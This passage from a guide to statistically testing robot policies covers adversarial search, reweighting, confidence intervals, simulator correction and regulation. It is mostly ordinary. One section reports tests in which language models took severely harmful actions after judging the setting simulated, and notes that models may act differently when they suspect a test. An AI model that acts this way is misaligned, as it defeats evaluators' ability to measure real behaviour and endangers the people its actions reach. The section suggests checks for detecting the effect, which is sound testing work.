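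Suppose the adversary ran 1,000 tests, with 540 failures among 900 wet glasses and 2 among 100 dry ones. Reweighting gives 2.6 percent again, but the estimate is unstable because 77 percent of it comes from two dropped dry glasses. The 100 dry tests had a 13 percent chance of including no failures, which would have reduced the estimate to 0.6 percent. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use. The estimate would be most precise if only about 34 of the 1,000 tests used wet glasses.

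The 60 percent may be wrong too, because an adversary doesn't choose wet glasses at random. If heavy glasses with thin stems fall more often, it will choose more of those. In principle, a tester can correct for this by weighting each result by the scene's probability in real use divided by the probability that the search would choose it. But an adaptive search keeps changing the second probability, and a repair program or a language model that rewrites scenes can make it impossible to calculate. It is simpler to use the search only to learn that wetness matters, then draw new wet and dry scenes at random and calculate the rate from those.

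### When nobody knows the deployment distribution

The tester needs separate evidence for the weights. If 5 percent of the glasses are wet instead of 1 percent, the robot's failure rate is 4.9 percent, and if 10 percent are wet, it is 7.8 percent. A tester who watches 300 glasses at the site and counts three wet ones can say with 95 percent confidence that the share of wet glasses is between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. Even if the tester knew both drop rates exactly, the failure rate could be from 2.1 to 3.7 percent.

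A condition that nobody has thought of gets a weight of zero. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives two examples from robot companies. Fauna Robotics' robot walked well on almost every surface until it met a textured carpet with extremely high friction. Fetch Robotics simulated a warehouse where people always went to the nearest robot. Real people did not always do so, and this small difference greatly affected its software's performance. A wider search in simulation would have helped with the carpet only if the permitted range of friction had included the carpet's.

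When the weights are uncertain, the tester can report the failure rate for each condition and let users apply their own weights. A restaurant that washes glasses just before the robot handles them would weight the conditions differently from a shop that sells new ones.

The weights also show which repairs matter most. If the developer makes wet glasses as easy to handle as dry ones, the failure rate falls from 2.6 to 2.0 percent. Halving the drop rate for dry glasses instead would lower it to 1.6 percent, even though the adversary found only two failures with dry glasses. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. The number of such faults is a poor measure of reliability, and fixing them all may hardly improve it. A rare failure can still deserve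 priority if it is more harmful, for instance if wet glasses tend to shatter near people.

### What a random sample can show

If the tester draws scenes at random from the deployment distribution, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If k of n rollouts fail, the limits satisfy:

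P(k or more failures, if the rate is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(k or fewer failures, if the rate is the upper limit) = 0.025

When k is 0, the lower limit is 0. The table gives the intervals for two outcomes.

| Rollouts | Interval if 10 percent fail, % | Interval if none fail, % |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 to 31.7 | 0 to 16.8 |
| 50 | 3.3 to 21.8 | 0 to 7.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 to 17.6 | 0 to 3.6 |
| 300 | 6.8 to 14.0 | 0 to 1.2 |

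These intervals assume the rollouts are independent. If a tester runs 20 scenes five times each and the robot always does the same thing in the same scene, the 100 rollouts contain no more information than 20. The interval for a 10 percent failure rate is then 1.2 to 31.7 percent instead of 4.9 to 17.6 percent. The tester can avoid this mistake by calculating one success rate per scene and treating the scenes as the sample. The intervals also describe one version of the policy in one setting, and a software update or a change in the surroundings can alter the true rate.

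A large random sample of simulated rollouts can give a very narrow confidence interval, but only for the simulated failure rate. If the simulator's friction is wrong, that rate may differ from the real robot's, and even a million rollouts won't correct the difference.

### When a test finds no failures

After 300 random scenes without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.2 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent requires about 3,700 successes in a row, which would take 250 hours of robot time at Sandhu and colleagues' rate of 14.8 real rollouts an hour.

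A search that finds no failures does not give a limit of this kind, because its scenes are not a random sample of real use. They may include the ones where failure is most likely, or they may miss a large region. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that the remaining risk is still unknown even after testers reach 100 percent coverage by some measure. Even if a robot succeeds once in every kind of scene, that is weak evidence about the other scenes of each kind.

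Still, an unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that a policy is reliable if the adversary has been shown to find failures. A tester can check this by planting faults. For example, they could make a copy of the policy that closes the gripper too early whenever the object is near the left edge of the table, then run the search on the copy with the usual budget. If the adversary finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is about 68 to 99 percent. That figure applies only to faults like the planted ones, and real faults may be harder to find. If the adversary finds only 4 of the 20, its failure to find anything in the original policy is very weak evidence that the policy is reliable.

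### Correcting many simulated rollouts with a few real ones

A tester can combine scarce real rollouts with biased simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with a method called SureSim. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique in which a small set of reliable measurements corrects a large set of predictions.

The tester draws many scenes from the deployment distribution and simulates them all. They choose some of these scenes at random and run them on the real robot as well. The estimate is:

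corrected success = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired scenes

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70 percent of all simulated scenes. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 68 percent of the time in simulation and 60 percent of the time on the real robot. Then:

0.70 + (0.60 − 0.68) = 0.62

The simulated success rate was 8 points too high in the paired scenes, so the tester subtracts 8 points from the overall simulated rate. The corrected estimate is slightly higher than the real rate of 60 percent because the 50 paired scenes happened to be a little harder than average in the simulator.

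How much this helps depends on how often the simulator and the real robot disagree about individual scenes. If they disagree in 6 of the 50, and the tester has run a very large number of simulations, an approximate 95 percent interval is 0.53 to 0.71. The 50 real rollouts alone would give 0.46 to 0.74. If they disagree in 14 or more scenes, the correction adds more uncertainty than it removes, and the tester would get a better estimate from the real rollouts alone. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the 50 paired scenes.

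SureSim tested two policies on a real Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The extra simulations used more than 2,100 objects from existing collections. Each rollout received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. To steady the prediction, SureSim simulated 20 slightly different positions for each real one and averaged the scores.

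| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The diffusion policy had learned to pick up only a tomato, so most of the objects were new to it. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, its 90 percent confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real results alone. That is only 14 percent narrower, but achieving the same reduction with real trials alone would take about a third more of them.

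The last row leaves out the starting position that was hardest for π0. Without it, the policy's success rate was fairly high everywhere, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A simulator that saves real trials when a test mixes easy and hard scenes can therefore save none for the same policy when all the scenes are about equally hard. The scenes an adversary finds are often closer to equally hard.

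SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, but only if the real and simulated scenes come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the extra simulated objects came from other collections, and the researchers only removed those that had no counterpart among the real ones. The experiments therefore support the reduction in real trials better than the accuracy of the intervals for these objects.

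A tester can't use scenes chosen by an adversary to correct the simulated success rate. Suppose the robot failed in simulation in all 50 paired scenes, but the real robot succeeded in 30 of them. The simulated success rate in these scenes is 0 and the real rate is 0.60, so the formula adds 0.60 to the overall simulated rate of 0.70 and gives an impossible success rate of 130 percent. Hardware trials of reported failures measure the share that are false alarms, but the tester needs a separate random sample to correct the overall rate.

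### Comparing two policies

The mix of conditions in a test can determine which policy has the lower failure rate. Suppose a second policy drops 5 percent of wet glasses and 3 percent of dry ones. When 1 percent of the glasses are wet, it fails 3.0 percent of the time and the first policy fails 2.6 percent. In a test where 90 percent are wet, the second policy fails 4.8 percent of the time and the first fails 54 percent. The second policy is better in practice only if more than about 1.8 percent of the glasses are wet.

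Rankings on fixed benchmarks also depend on which tasks are included. According to Understanding Robots, the language model GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo's simulated ranking, ahead of specialised robot models. It did very well on tasks that require knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The 42 tasks included enough knowledge and reasoning tasks to put it on top, and a few more precision tasks might have changed the order.

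To find out which of two policies fails less often in use, a tester should run both on the same random scenes. Using the same scenes also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the first policy fails in 30 of 200 scenes and the second in 20. If each policy ran on a different set of scenes, two equally good policies would show a gap at least this large by chance about 13 percent of the time. If both ran on the same scenes, the tester can look at only the scenes where the results differ. If the first policy alone failed in 15 of these and the second alone failed in the other 5, two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven by chance about 4 percent of the time. Testers who want to stop as soon as the answer is clear need a method that allows for repeated checking, such as the sequential tests cited in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

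To compare how hard policies are to defeat, the tester runs a separate search for failures against each one, with the same budget, permitted edits and failure criterion, and repeats each search several times. If one search gets 3,200 rollouts and another gets 800, the policy that faced the longer search will usually look easier to defeat.

Scenes from a search for one policy's failures don't give a fair comparison with another policy. If two policies each fail in 5 percent of scenes, but never in the same ones, the second will look perfect in the scenes where the first fails. Pooling equal numbers of scenes from a search against each policy, then rerunning both policies on the whole pool, removes this advantage. The result shows how each policy performs in scenes where the other fails, but it doesn't give a failure rate in use.

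### Retesting a repaired policy

A developer who retrains a policy on the failures from a search will want to run those scenes again. If the new policy succeeds in them, part of the improvement may be luck. Suppose the old policy fails 30 percent of the time in every scene, and the search keeps any scene where it fails once. On a second run, the old policy would succeed in about 70 percent of those scenes without any retraining. The developer should therefore rerun the old policy alongside the new one and compare the two new results.

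Success in the old scenes also doesn't show that the policy has become harder to defeat. The retrained π0.5 did much better on new scenes from the search that produced its training scenes than on scenes from a different search. Both searches had targeted the original policy. The retrained policy may have new weaknesses, which only a fresh search against it can find.

The new search needs the same budget as the first and new random seeds. If it starts from the old failures, it will use much of its budget on scenes that the developer has just fixed. The tester also needs a random sample from the deployment distribution to check that ordinary performance has not fallen. If there are several rounds of search and repair, the tester should set aside some conditions that the developer never sees. Otherwise, the policy may overfit to the kinds of failure that one adversary tends to find.

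### Robots run by general-purpose language models

A language model that controls a robot may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. After five practice episodes per task, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 new scenes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. These scores measure competence, and a model that recognises that a kitchen is simulated might be equally competent but less careful. Evidence for this comes from software agents. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the real internet. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 percent of runs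 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, and both did so only after they had described the setting as fake. Because the setting was in fact fake, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. It also does not know how often the conditions that led to these actions occur in deployment.

Robots may or may not show the same effect. If they do, a test could give false alarms because the model takes more risks in simulation, or miss failures because the model suspects a test and behaves well. A model could also mistake a real room for a simulated one, much as Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. To check for an effect, a tester could run the same scenes with three versions of the instructions: one that describes the scene as real, one that describes it as simulated and one that doesn't mention which it is. If the model takes more risks when it reads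 that the scene is simulated, the tester needs to check the simulated failure rate on hardware, using harmless props. Reading the model's written reasoning can help too, but models don't always write down what affects their decisions.

### How regulators treat simulation evidence

Regulators of self-driving cars have already had to decide when to accept simulated results. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles, and one part covers the credibility of the simulation software. It names five properties to assess:

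- capability: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it;
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data;
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability: what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits this vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

The authority judges these by how the manufacturer manages its models, the experience of the people involved, the description of the models, the origin of the data, and the checks on accuracy and uncertainty. The manufacturer must keep every version of the software that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to its version. Experience matters because someone who doesn't understand a simulator's limits can easily misread its results.

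The assessment ends by defining an "envelope", the range of uses for which the simulation counts as evidence. The envelope is useful in adversarial testing because a search tends to move towards extreme scenes. If a tester has compared the simulator with real grasps only for bottles between 0.3 and 0.8 kg, a simulated failure at 1.0 kg lies outside the envelope. That failure may justify a hardware trial, but neither it nor a simulated success at the same mass can support a safety claim by itself.

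The regulation also defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A safety claim for a robot that puts away glasses might similarly compare it with a person doing the same job, if anyone has recorded how often people drop glasses or get hurt.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for automated valet parking as a first step towards approving driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers. It did not change the credibility rules for simulation. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, offers technical guidance on assessing a virtual toolchain.

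The United Nations has taken a similar approach in its international regulation for driverless systems, which its vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of a related draft, describes simulation as one part of the evidence, alongside track and real-road tests. At a meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that they rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs). Monitoring is also the most direct way to find out how often each condition really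 occurs, which affects the failure rate.

These rules apply to road vehicles. Robot arms and humanoids come under other standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, so meeting the credibility criteria for cars does not get a robot approved. A robot maker who plans to rely on simulation should ask the assessor, before testing begins, what evidence about the simulator they will accept. The documents EU rules require from car makers would be a sensible starting point.

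### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge the results of an adversarial test only if the report includes:

- the claim it makes: that certain failures exist, how often they occur, or that the robot is safe enough;
- the exact version of the policy, how it controls the robot, and the instructions it received;
- the simulator version, its settings, the measured properties and the range of scenes in which someone has compared it with reality;
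- the permitted edits, and who chose their limits;
- the failure criterion and the scorer's error rates in both directions;
- the search method, every rollout it used, and the result of random sampling with the same budget;
- the number of hardware trials, how the tester chose the scenes, and how many failures remain unconfirmed;
- the deployment distribution, where it came from, and the failure rate under other plausible weights;
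- confidence intervals, with the number of independent scenes as well as rollouts;
- for a retrained policy, which scenes it trained on and what a fresh search found.
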